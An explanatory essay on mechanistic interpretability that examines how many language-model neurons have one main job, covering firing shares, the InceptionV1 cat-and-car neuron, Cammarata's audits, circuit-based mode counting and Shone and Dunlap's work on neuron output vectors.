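Larger models had higher scores for code and mathematics and lower scores for general prose and conversation. Random samples of other neurons had fairly stable preferences across model sizes. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of data for the same number of tokens, so the larger ones had not seen more code. The same shift occurred in Qwen 2.5.

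The mathematics category is narrow. All its text came from one dataset, DM Mathematics, which made up only 3% of tokens, and papers from scientific archives counted as formal writing. The larger models may have gained neurons for that dataset's format as well as for mathematics in general.

The data-filtering test shows how specialised a single neuron can be. Dravid and colleagues chose a JavaScript neuron in Pythia-6.9B based on its activity on the Pile, then tested it on a collection of functions in six programming languages, where JavaScript made up about 6% of the tokens. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activity and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, the size of the whole JavaScript part. This selection recovered nearly all the JavaScript.

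They then trained GPT2-1.5B, which had seen little code, on the selected functions and tested it on new JavaScript. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Extra training data | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|
| None | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 3.59 |
| Functions chosen by a non-Rosetta neuron | 3.23 |
| Functions chosen by the Rosetta Neuron | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript functions | 3.01 |

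The non-Rosetta neuron, from the same layer, recovered hardly more JavaScript than random selection, but its selections helped more than random ones, perhaps because it favoured related web languages such as PHP. The test convincingly shows that one neuron can separate JavaScript from five other languages. It compares only one neuron of each kind, so it gives little indication of how many Rosetta Neurons are this selective.

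### Firing shares remain unmeasured

Dravid and colleagues count neurons and test selectivity using output weights or the strongest examples, but they don't report how often Rosetta Neurons fire. A neuron also doesn't have to be a specialist to match across models. For example, a neuron that tracks position in the sentence could recur in every model and fire on most tokens.

The best evidence comes from smaller models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) reports the activity of neurons in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M on 100 million tokens. Neurons that recurred in models trained from different random starting points typically fired less often than others in their layer. They also had large negative biases, like the monosemantic neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' toy models. This is consistent with shared neurons being mostly specialists that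 fire infrequently, and it counts against capacity theory's prediction that the neurons that fire most often should usually be the closest to monosemantic.

The threshold may exaggerate the difference, because Gurnee and colleagues counted every value above zero as a firing. For most of the non-recurring neurons, the input to the activation function was roughly normally distributed. If its average is close to zero, such a neuron counts as firing on about half of all tokens, although many of those firings are weak. A higher threshold would remove many of these weak firings and could leave the recurring neurons with a much larger share of the total.

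The number of specialists can grow while their share of firings falls, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has 40,000 neurons, of which 1,000 are specialists that each fire on 0.5% of tokens, while the rest each fire on 10%. On an average token, 5 specialists and 3,900 other neurons fire, so specialists account for about 0.13% of all firings. Now suppose a model with ten times as many neurons has 4,000 specialists, in line with an exponent of 0.6, and the firing rates stay the same. On an average token, 20 specialists and 39,600 other neurons fire, so the specialists' share falls to about 0.05%.

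The share could also rise if the other neurons fired less often in larger models, or if the new specialists responded to common kinds of text.

The clustered-data study also doesn't show what share of firings comes from specialists, because its averages count every specialised neuron equally. Suppose each of the 609 specialised ReLU neurons in the first experiment fired on every input from its own cluster and no others. With 25 equally common clusters, the average input would produce about 24 specialist firings. If the other 3,270 active neurons each fired on half of all inputs, they would add 1,635 firings per input on average. Specialists would then account for about 1.5% of firings, despite being 16% of active neurons. If the others each fired on only 1% of inputs, the specialists' share would be about 43%.

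## Counting the jobs a single neuron does

Firing share can also describe a single neuron. Instead of dividing a layer's firings among its neurons, we sort one neuron's firings into groups and work out how large each group is. A group of firings with the same cause or function is a *mode*. If mode $m$ has $n_m$ firings, its share is

$$q_m = \frac{n_m}{\sum_k n_k}$$

We could say that a neuron has one "main job" if its largest share is above a cut-off, such as 90%, though this is not an established measure. As with selectivity, we have to decide which firings to group together and how weak a firing to count.

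The result can also change if we add up effects instead of counting firings. Suppose a neuron fires 60 times in one mode and 40 times in another, and each firing reduces the model's prediction error by 10 units in the first mode and 0.8 units in the second. The first mode then has 60% of the firings but 95% of the effect, so the neuron passes a 90% test only if we measure effects.

### The cat-and-car neuron

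The best-known polysemantic neuron, 4e:55 in InceptionV1, shows how hard it can be to decide which firings belong together. InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google built in 2014. According to an early description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, the neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. For years, researchers cited the neuron as evidence that networks put unrelated things in the same neuron.

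Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped make that case but has now changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he labels an informal working hypothesis, he argues that most neurons are much easier to understand than the field believed. He now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which occurs both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

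The new reading explains firings that "cats and cars" doesn't. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also fires for V-shaped flames and fox faces. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes inhibit it. A dobermann's face looks more like a cat's than a pool table does, so these examples suggest that the neuron responds to shape rather than subject.

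The subject of the image may also matter. Cat legs, the third item in the early description, have no obvious V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. A researcher could test this by showing the network plain V shapes, and cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V. If both sets excite the neuron, shape and subject each play a part.

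Finding a common thread after the fact is also easier than it sounds. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The example is meant to show that an apparent jumble can have a hidden logic, but an imaginative person or a language model could probably find some link between almost any five things.

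One control would be to mix the top examples of two real neurons at random and ask the same judge to describe each mixture as if it came from one neuron. If the judge finds "one main job" in 90% of real neurons, that result is much weaker evidence if it also finds one in 30% of the mixtures than if it does so in only 2%. A proposed description should also predict whether the neuron fires on new examples. If "made in Italy" is right, the neuron should not fire on red sports cars from Germany.

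### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron takes on new triggers related to its existing ones, then others related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron might find no connection between "iy" and the phrase.

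The idea goes back to OpenAI's 2021 paper *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks*, which describes a neuron in the image and text model CLIP that responds to a picture of a spider, a picture of the word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man. The three look almost nothing alike but are closely related in meaning. The researchers called such neurons extreme examples of "multi-faceted" neurons, which respond to several distinct cases of a more general idea.

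Recursive generalization and superposition both allow one neuron to have several triggers. In superposition, two things can share a neuron because they rarely occur together, even if they have nothing else in common. Under recursive generalization, a neuron's triggers are things the network treats as similar, so knowing one should help in guessing the others.

To test that difference, a judge could look at one of a neuron's modes and try to pick another from a list of ten, with the other nine taken from different neurons. If the groupings were arbitrary, the judge would be right about 10% of the time. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training offer another test, since new triggers should appear next to older ones. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. But he doesn't claim to have looked everywhere, and a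 researcher is more likely to remember a chain like "iy" to "do it yourself" than a neuron that never made sense.

Some of his cases show that a neuron's seemingly different triggers can turn out to be the same when checked carefully. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes his account of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a code that rewrites data as letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr" ("pro" becomes "cHJv" in Base64), so the neuron was responding to the same letters in a form that a human reader wouldn't recognise.

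Chains of related triggers make it harder to say what counts as one job. Each trigger in a chain can be similar to the next even when the first and last are very different. For example, a neuron might have 60% of its firings on "iy", 30% on "diy" and 10% on "do it yourself". It would have one main job if all three counted as one mode, but its largest share would be only 60% if each counted separately.

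### A cleaner InceptionV1

Cammarata also argues that some neurons really were confusing, but for a reason other than superposition. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He blames problems in the network's architecture, which made later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He then trained a version of the same size on the same data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

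If the figures hold up, the number of neurons alone can't explain why the original neurons were hard to interpret, because that number didn't change. This counts against a simple version of the capacity argument but doesn't refute the argument in general, since a better architecture could also use the same neurons more effectively. The result also depends on what Cammarata counts as easy to interpret, so ratings from an independent judge who didn't know which version each neuron came from would make it much stronger.

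He trained the improved network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. In the smaller networks, he found neurons that represented broader concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. One neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. In the terms used here, the smaller networks' neurons were more general but still monosemantic.

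Toy models of superposition could not have shown this, because their features are usually independent numbers, with no broader category that a neuron could cover instead. Real photographs contain such categories. Two kinds of car, for example, excite many of the same earlier neurons, so a single later neuron can easily respond to both.

Cammarata's account fits less well with several of Dravid and colleagues' vision models. As these models grew, neurons without a match less often showed one coherent feature. Differences in architecture may explain this, or GPT-5.4, which judged the images, may have missed abstract patterns like the one Cammarata found in 4e:55.

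Cammarata also rejects the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons, and they thought later neurons would recover the car from that combination. He now says that no later neuron does this, and he knows of no second published circuit of this kind. The lack of a second example is weak evidence if few people have searched for one.

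### The audits of language models

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models.

Earlier figures were far lower. When Bricken and colleagues studied their one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI studied GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has since examined a random sample of 500 of the model's neurons and now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning.

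| Audit | Model | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that are interpretable by an automatic score | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different measures, as thezvi also points out. In the 2023 project, a language model wrote a description of each neuron, and the score depended on how well a model could predict the neuron's activity from that description. A neuron with one main meaning can still score badly, for example because the description is vague or the neuron responds much more strongly to some cases than to others.

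Both GPT-2 XL figures describe the same network, so a difference between models can't explain the gap between them. Better tools, a different question, or both could explain it. Someone would need to run the 2023 test on the new descriptions to separate these two effects. Sampling error is a smaller problem, at about four percentage points in either direction for 500 neurons, although this doesn't cover errors of judgement. If 30% of neurons don't have one main meaning, that is still about 92,000 neurons in this fairly small model.

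The Qwen figure counts poles rather than neurons, and a gated neuron can have a different job at each of its two poles. If 90% of poles passed and a neuron's two poles were independent, both would pass in 81% of neurons, and some of those neurons would still have two different jobs. This matters less for GPT-2 XL, whose activation function never goes far below zero. That difference is another reason the 70% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

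All these percentages also depend on whether weak firings are counted. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. As an invented example, suppose it has 100 strong firings on the Titanic, 300 weak ones on voyages and 200 weak ones on steam engines. The Titanic accounts for 100% of the firings at a threshold high enough to exclude the weak ones, but only 17% at a threshold low enough to include them, where "voyages" becomes the largest mode. Cammarata says that including weak firings usually adds related meanings and seldom makes a neuron unintelligible.

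The Titanic neuron also shows how a tool can make a neuron appear to have a second job. Some of the neuron's firings seemed unrelated to the ship, but they often occurred where the next word was "boat". The tool didn't detect this connection because it used only the text before each firing.

### The dispute over "one main job"

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

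The objection is reasonable, because the definition largely determines the percentage. Cammarata's definition counts a pole as having one main job even if it has small, related offshoots, and people can disagree about which offshoots qualify. A neuron that detects both the letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself" has two meanings on a strict definition, but on Cammarata's it may have one job that has grown.

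Cammarata concedes in the essay that the share depends on thresholds and on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms from two languages count together. He nearly left the number out, but early reviewers wanted at least a rough figure. He mainly argues that the exact count matters little and that why things share a neuron matters more. He estimates that about 97% of neurons in the samples he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted, though he notes that these samples were small.

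He goes further in a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, calling monosemanticity "almost the wrong question". He suggests asking what a neuron lets through and keeps out, because its job is often to control the flow of information to part of the network. This position is coherent, but it makes the 90% figure less useful as an answer to Nanda. If the number of meanings is the wrong thing to count, a high percentage of neurons with one main job can't be strong evidence that networks are easy to understand.

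The two accounts disagree less about individual neurons than it may seem. Both could be consistent with the same list of triggers for the "diy" neuron and differ only on how to count them. The test with ten candidate modes could help to answer the separate question of whether the triggers are related, without a definition of "one job".

### Grouping firings by circuit

Tigges and colleagues offer a more objective way to count jobs in their companion paper to the essay, published in November 2026. They study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and group a neuron's firings mainly by what they do in the network, and secondarily by whether the texts look alike to a human reader. Cammarata is one of the five authors, and all of them work with Goodfire, so the paper adds detail to his case but isn't an independent check.

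Their procedure has three main steps:

1. Take a strong firing of the neuron and trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used its output. Together these form the firing's *subcircuit*.
2. Work out from the subcircuits what function the neuron performs on each occasion.
3. Cluster the subcircuits. Each cluster is a mode.

Attribution methods make the tracing possible. In a simple version, the contribution of an earlier neuron $j$ to a firing of strength $a$ is

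$$c_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial a_j}$$

where $a_j$ is the earlier neuron's activity and the derivative measures how much $a$ changes when $a_j$ changes slightly. An earlier neuron with an activity of 2 and a derivative of 1.5 contributes 3. Another with an activity of 4 and a derivative of 0.1 contributes only 0.4, although it is twice as active. The same calculation can run forwards, from the neuron to later ones. It is an approximation, because a derivative describes small changes and a gate can open or close when the change is large.

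Comparing subcircuits is practical only if each one is fairly small. If every firing depended on tiny contributions from thousands of neurons, the clusters would be much harder to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that circuits are small enough. They found that circuits described with MLP neurons are as sparse as those described with SAE latents, and they built a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through neurons.

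Grouping a neuron's firings by subcircuit can give different results from grouping them by text. A reader might sort the firings of a detector for the written word "bank" into two groups, rivers and money, but they form one mode if the same spelling neurons cause all of them and the same later neurons use them. Conversely, two firings on similar news reports could belong to different modes if a name caused one and the grammar of the sentence caused the other.

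Counting a neuron's jobs by its circuits still takes some judgement, as the "diy" neuron shows. The letters "diy" and the phrase "do it yourself" presumably reach the neuron through different earlier neurons, but later neurons may use both firings in the same way. Clustering mostly by causes would then give two modes, and clustering mostly by uses would give one. The number of clusters also depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to be grouped together.

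Later neurons can distinguish between a neuron's several modes by combining its activity with that of other neurons. Suppose neuron A has an activity of 1 on both place names and storms, and neuron B has an activity of 1 on any text about weather. A later neuron that calculates $\text{ReLU}(A + B - 1.5)$ stays off when only one of them is active and has an activity of 0.5 when both are. It therefore activates on storms but not on most place names, although a place name in a weather forecast would also activate it. Tigges and colleagues include two case studies of how the model distinguishes a neuron's different meanings.

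### How many modes neurons have

Tigges and colleagues sort neurons into those with one mode, those with mostly one mode and those with several. They report that most neurons have either a single mode or one whose causal effect far outweighs that of the others. Neurons with several important modes usually have only a few, which the method can identify. The researchers also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

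This claim is more cautious than the essay's 90%. "A majority" allows for many neurons with several important modes, and it groups neurons that have one mode with neurons that only mostly have one. That difference matters to anyone who needs to know everything a neuron does. Because causal effect determines which mode dominates, a neuron can count as "mostly one mode" even when a substantial share of its firings belong to other modes.

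The analysis concentrates on strong firings. This is reasonable because removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's mixture-of-experts neurons raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. But it also makes the analysis more likely to find a small number of modes, since it may miss those that consist only of weak firings, like the steam engines in the Titanic example.

The number of modes also needs a baseline, because a clustering algorithm might find two or three clusters in almost anything. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as baselines, the kind of comparison that undercut the apparent patterns in BERT. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, and descriptions of them worked as well, there would be no special reason to treat neurons as the network's natural parts.

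A random direction is still a fairly weak baseline. It mixes so many neurons that it should rarely have a clear trigger, so a neuron with five unrelated modes could easily seem selective by comparison. A stronger baseline would combine just two or three neurons. Each combination would be polysemantic by design, and a good method should find about as many modes in it as its component neurons have in total.

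### Testing the descriptions

If a neuron has few modes, a short description should be enough to predict its behaviour. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. They then tested how much another model could do with a description alone:

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell passages where the neuron fires from random text | 95% accuracy |
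| Simulation | Predict the neuron's activity token by token where it is strongly active | Recovers 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Input synthesis | Write new text that excites the neuron | Stronger firings than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

Simulation is the most demanding of the three tests. The researchers switch the neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then measure how much of that damage the simulated activity repairs. The 73% is a share of the most damage that could be repaired. If switching the neuron off caused 10 units of damage and at most 8 were repairable, 73% would be about 5.8 units, or 58% of the total damage. The 2023 project also predicted activity from a description, but the two sets of results aren't comparable because Tigges and colleagues measure repaired damage and concentrate on strong activity.

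Detection against random text is much easier. Random passages rarely resemble the text that triggers a neuron, so an overly broad description scores only slightly worse than an accurate one, as with Quirke and colleagues' latent for the verb "search". Near misses would make a better test, such as passages about Utah or Denver for a neuron that supposedly detects Colorado.

A description can also score well on the detection test while leaving out a mode. Suppose half the test passages contain a firing, and the description covers only a mode with 90% of the firings. A judge who follows it correctly will miss 10% of the firing passages and make no mistakes on the others, for an accuracy of 95%. The average score can therefore be high even if every description leaves out a tenth of its neuron's firings.

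Input synthesis can't reveal such gaps either, because one mode is enough to make the neuron fire very strongly. It does show that a description captures something that drives the neuron, and the researchers can't have got this result by choosing favourable examples from existing text.

The paper also evaluates *mode classification*, which concerns the individual modes. The result depends on whether every firing or every mode has equal weight. If a neuron has two modes, with 95% and 5% of its firings, a description that covers only the larger one is correct for 95% of the firings but only half of the modes.

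### A mode with 5% of the firings

One of the neurons that Tigges and colleagues describe responds to Colorado but also has a rare Tornado mode. The two modes may be related through meaning, since tornadoes occur in Colorado, or through spelling, since both words end in "ado". Someone who read only the label "Colorado" would still not expect the neuron to fire on tornadoes.

With invented numbers, suppose a neuron like this fires 1,000 times in 10 million tokens, 950 times on Colorado and 50 on tornadoes. Suppose also that only 60 tokens in the sample concern tornadoes.

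| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the neuron's firings on Colorado | 95% |
| Accuracy of the label "Colorado" in a detection test where half the passages contain a firing | 97.5% |
| Share of tornado tokens on which the neuron fires | 83% |
| Share of firings on tornadoes in text with 100 times as many tornado tokens | 84% |

The neuron easily passes a 90% test for one main job, and its label does well in the detection test. But a researcher studying how the model handles tornadoes would look for weather labels and miss this neuron, which fires on five of every six tornado tokens. A neuron can be a large part of how the model represents a subject even when the mode for that subject is a tiny part of what the neuron does.

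The label also becomes unreliable when the text changes. In a collection of storm reports with the same amount of text about Colorado but 100 times as much about tornadoes, the neuron would fire 950 times on Colorado and 5,000 times on tornadoes. Someone who used the neuron to find passages about Colorado would be wrong most of the time, and deleting it to make the model forget Colorado might also damage the model's knowledge of tornadoes.

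Rare modes are easy to miss in a small sample. If a researcher draws $n$ firings at random, the chance of missing a mode with share $q$ is $(1-q)^n$. With 20 firings, the chance of missing a 5% mode is 36%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a mode at least once, the researcher needs 59 firings for a 5% mode and 299 for a 1% mode. One example is seldom enough to recognise a mode, and a 95% chance of seeing three examples of a 5% mode requires about 125 firings. The 20 strongest firings are even less reliable than a random sample, because they may all come from the main mode if the rare one is slightly weaker.

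According to Hindustan Times, Nanda is concerned more broadly that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. If the danger lay only in the combination, a list of the neuron's own modes would not reveal it.

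A larger sample of the neuron's firings helps with rare modes, but a researcher interested in a particular rare case can do better by starting from that case. In the example, the researcher could collect passages about tornadoes and list every neuron that fires strongly on them, whatever its label. The neuron labelled "Colorado" would appear near the top of the list, because it fires on 50 of the 60 tornado tokens.

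## Testing what a neuron adds to the model's output

Even a complete list of a neuron's modes would mostly describe what activates it. The neuron affects later layers only through what it adds to the residual stream, which can look very different from its triggers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, one neuron responds to a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and to a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases.

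Shone and Dunlap (2026) use this example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* to answer three common objections to studying neurons: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which published it on its research blog in November 2026.

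### One fixed vector

Every MLP neuron has a single output vector $w$. When its activity on a token is $a$, it adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compares a neuron to a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. For a neuron, the context determines when the vector is added. The context can also change the vector's strength and sign, but a neuron can't add one direction for software and a different one for the Gospels.

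The size of the contribution depends on $w$ as well as on $a$. In a gated neuron, if we multiply $w_{\text{in}}$, the input weights outside the gate, by 10 and divide $w$ by 10, every activity value becomes ten times larger while the network's output stays the same. A firing threshold of 1 would then count many more firings, but the length of $a\,w$ would not change. We can also multiply both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w$ by −1, which swaps the neuron's positive and negative poles without changing the output.

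*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, describes a neuron that promotes the word "an". It uses a score called congruence to measure how well the neuron's output vector matches a token. A commenter asked why it didn't use cosine similarity, which ignores the vector's length, since that length is partly arbitrary. Cosine similarity is better for describing the direction of a neuron's output, but measuring how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses a particular token also requires the vector's length and the neuron's activity.

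### Reading the output vector

The simplest way to interpret $w$ is to compare it with the unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. This works best near the end of the network, because a neuron in an early or middle layer may write something that later layers convert into a prediction, so its $w$ need not resemble any token's unembedding vector.

Shone and Dunlap use a tool called the J-lens, which takes these later layers into account. It builds on a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, a largely machine-written page of follow-up experiments, gives a short account of the calculation. It makes a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$, records how the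 final layer moves, and averages the response over many prompts and positions. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$, and the token scores for a neuron in that layer are

$$s = U J_\ell\, w$$

where $U$ is the table of unembedding vectors. For a toy example with two dimensions, let $w = (1, 0)$ and let the unembedding vector for "John" be $(0, 1)$. Compared directly, the two are perpendicular and the neuron seems to have nothing to do with John. But if later layers typically respond to each unit in the first coordinate by adding 0.8 to the second, then $J_\ell w = (1, 0.8)$ and the score for "John" is 0.8.

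Because $J_\ell$ is an average, it can hide an effect that depends on context. If later layers made the same vector raise a word's score in half of all contexts and lower it in the other half, the two effects would cancel. The lens also expresses every contribution as token scores, so it is poorly suited to contributions that aren't about any word, such as the signal for the model's own uncertainty that Sun and colleagues found among dense latents.

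The John neuron is number 2760 in layer 28, near the end of the model's 32 layers. Much of the earlier work relied on automatic descriptions of when a neuron fires, but the description for this neuron doesn't mention John. Its gate opens only when its activity is negative, so it adds $-w$. A researcher who read $w$ without checking the sign would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

### Switching a neuron off

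Reading a vector only suggests what a neuron does. To test the suggestion, researchers set the neuron's activity to zero and compare the model's predictions before and after. Suppose a neuron raises the score of "John" by 1. The model converts scores to probabilities exponentially, so removing the neuron divides the odds of "John" by about 2.7:

| Probability of "John" with the neuron | Without it | Rise in loss if "John" is correct |
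|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.3% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 0.62 |

The neuron makes the same contribution in both rows, but it has a far larger effect when the model's prediction is uncertain. A test on easy prompts alone could therefore make almost any neuron look useless. Setting a neuron's activity to zero can also mislead, because later layers have adapted to the usual value of a neuron that is active on nearly every token. Removing such a neuron may cause damage that has little to do with its meaning. Replacing its activity with its average value avoids some of this damage.

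*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a small project on Google's Gemma-2-2B, describes a neuron that looks polysemantic from its firings. When the researcher varied the neuron's activity or removed it, they found that it slightly but reliably favoured "Austin" over "the". The project took about 20 hours, as part of an application to a research programme, so it illustrates how such a test can change the interpretation of a neuron but is not evidence of how common such neurons are.

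Another test is to add a neuron's output vector where the neuron would not have fired. In their companion piece, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally did better than a search by keyword or similarity but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons therefore compared better with trained methods at steering, which depends on what they add, than at detection, which depends on when they fire. However, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with different methods on each task. They also selected neurons that looked suitable, so typical neurons may not do as well.

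### What this changes in the count

Selectivity describes what makes a neuron fire, so the John neuron is still a generalist if the categories are computing and religion. To count it as a specialist, we need to classify neurons by what they add to the model's output instead.

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, of which 20 have a narrow trigger and a clear effect on the output, and account for 5% of all firings. Another 50 have broad triggers but add one recognisable thing to the output, and they account for 60% of firings. Specialists then make up 20% of neurons and 5% of firings if we classify by input, but 70% of neurons and 65% of firings if we classify by output. This difference is larger than many of the disagreements in the literature about how interpretable neurons are.

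*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemanticity as widespread in language models and proposes a system of several AI agents to explain polysemantic neurons. It defines these as neurons that *respond* to several distinct concepts. A model could have many such neurons even if nearly all of them had one readable effect on its output, so this description and Shone and Dunlap's results can both be right.

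A neuron can also be a specialist by input but hard to summarise by output. For example, it might fire only on legal text yet slightly raise the scores of thousands of words.

### Two concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap audited a sample of cases and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of them. If superposition mixed unrelated concepts in neurons' outputs, many output vectors should be sums of unrelated parts, and the John neuron would push the model's output towards both "John" and, say, "carburettor" every time it fired.

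This is a share of firings, not of neurons. If 5% of neurons had a mixed output but fired only a fifth as often as the rest, they would account for about 1% of a random sample of firings. Sample size also matters, because even if none of 300 sampled firings were mixed, a true rate of 1% would still be barely plausible.

The words "at once" also exclude a kind of neuron that many people would call polysemantic. If $w$ raises the scores of words about winter and $-w$ raises the scores of words about banking, the neuron promotes winter words at one pole and banking words at the other, but never both at once. So even with a rate of 1%, a much higher proportion of neurons could have two unrelated effects, one at each pole.

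The count also depends on which concepts are judged unrelated. John the Ripper and John the Evangelist share only a name. The neuron makes one contribution if the concept is the word "John", and arguably two if the concepts are the tool and the saint. The word "bank" poses the same problem for inputs that "John" poses here for outputs. Treating the word as the concept is the natural choice for studying next-token prediction, because the model has to produce the same token in both cases. It is less helpful for studying what the model has learned about the saint.

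A second concept can also be too weak to notice. If an output vector is mostly "John" with a weaker component of something else, the highest-scoring tokens may all be versions of "John". As with modes, deliberately mixing two unrelated neurons would show how often the audit detects both concepts. If it detected only half of these artificial mixtures, the true rate would be nearer 2% than 1%, which is still low. Shone and Dunlap's figure would be consistent with outputs that are mostly arbitrary mixtures only if the audit were very insensitive.

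### Stable meaning across layers

An output vector would be less informative if its meaning depended on the layer. Earlier research suggested that it might, because a model's representation of a concept appears to change from layer to layer. If layer 10 represented "France" with one direction and layer 20 with another, a list of directions for one layer would be useless for the other.

Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is plausible because layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector from layer 10 is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between has cancelled it. Later layers have to read old and new contributions from the same stream, which is easier if both use the same directions.

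The words "roughly" and "most" allow for exceptions. Moving a vector to a different layer also changes which layers receive it. If it enters the stream later, the layers it skipped can't use it, and if it enters earlier, it passes through extra layers that may react to it. We should therefore expect some change in the effect even if the directions mean exactly the same thing in every layer.

This stability lets researchers compare neurons in different layers. If two neurons have nearly the same output vector, they probably contribute the same concept, even if one fires in layer 5 on computing manuals and the other in layer 25 on Bible commentaries. A researcher could group all of a model's neurons by output and count how many contribute to each concept. The more neurons there are in each group, the less plausible it is that each concept has only one unit.

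### Facts that many neurons carry

Shone and Dunlap's third result is that they usually had to change many neurons before a model recalled a fact incorrectly. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and they formed several separate paths to the answer.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model has to complete "The fourth Gospel is traditionally attributed to", and four neurons add to the scores of three candidates:

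| Neuron | John | Luke | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal names | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Gospel authors | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| "John", triggered by "fourth Gospel" | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| "John", triggered by "attributed to" after a Gospel | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.8 | 2.5 | 0 |

All four neurons have a readable effect, but none of them contains the fact. If we switch off any one, "John" still leads by at least 0.5. "John" and "Luke" tie only when both "John" neurons are off. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

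This answers only part of the objection about facts. It suggests that a researcher can understand how a model recalls a fact by examining the neurons involved, which would be impossible if those neurons were arbitrary. It gives no reason to expect that a researcher could find a single neuron that stores the fact. Deleting every neuron in the table to remove the fact would also damage the model's knowledge of Luke and of names in general.

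### How many neurons a token needs

Counting how many neurons a model needs on each token tests the idea of one unit per concept more broadly than studying facts alone. If a typical token involved a few dozen concepts and each had its own neuron, a few dozen neurons should be nearly enough.

Tigges and colleagues measured this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, a *router* in each mixture-of-experts layer picks a few of the layer's sub-networks, or experts, which together have 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept only the 320 most active of these neurons on each token, about 7.8%, set the rest to zero, and reported a 2.9% rise in loss. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that is a rise of 0.058, meaning the probability of the correct token falls by about 6% on average.

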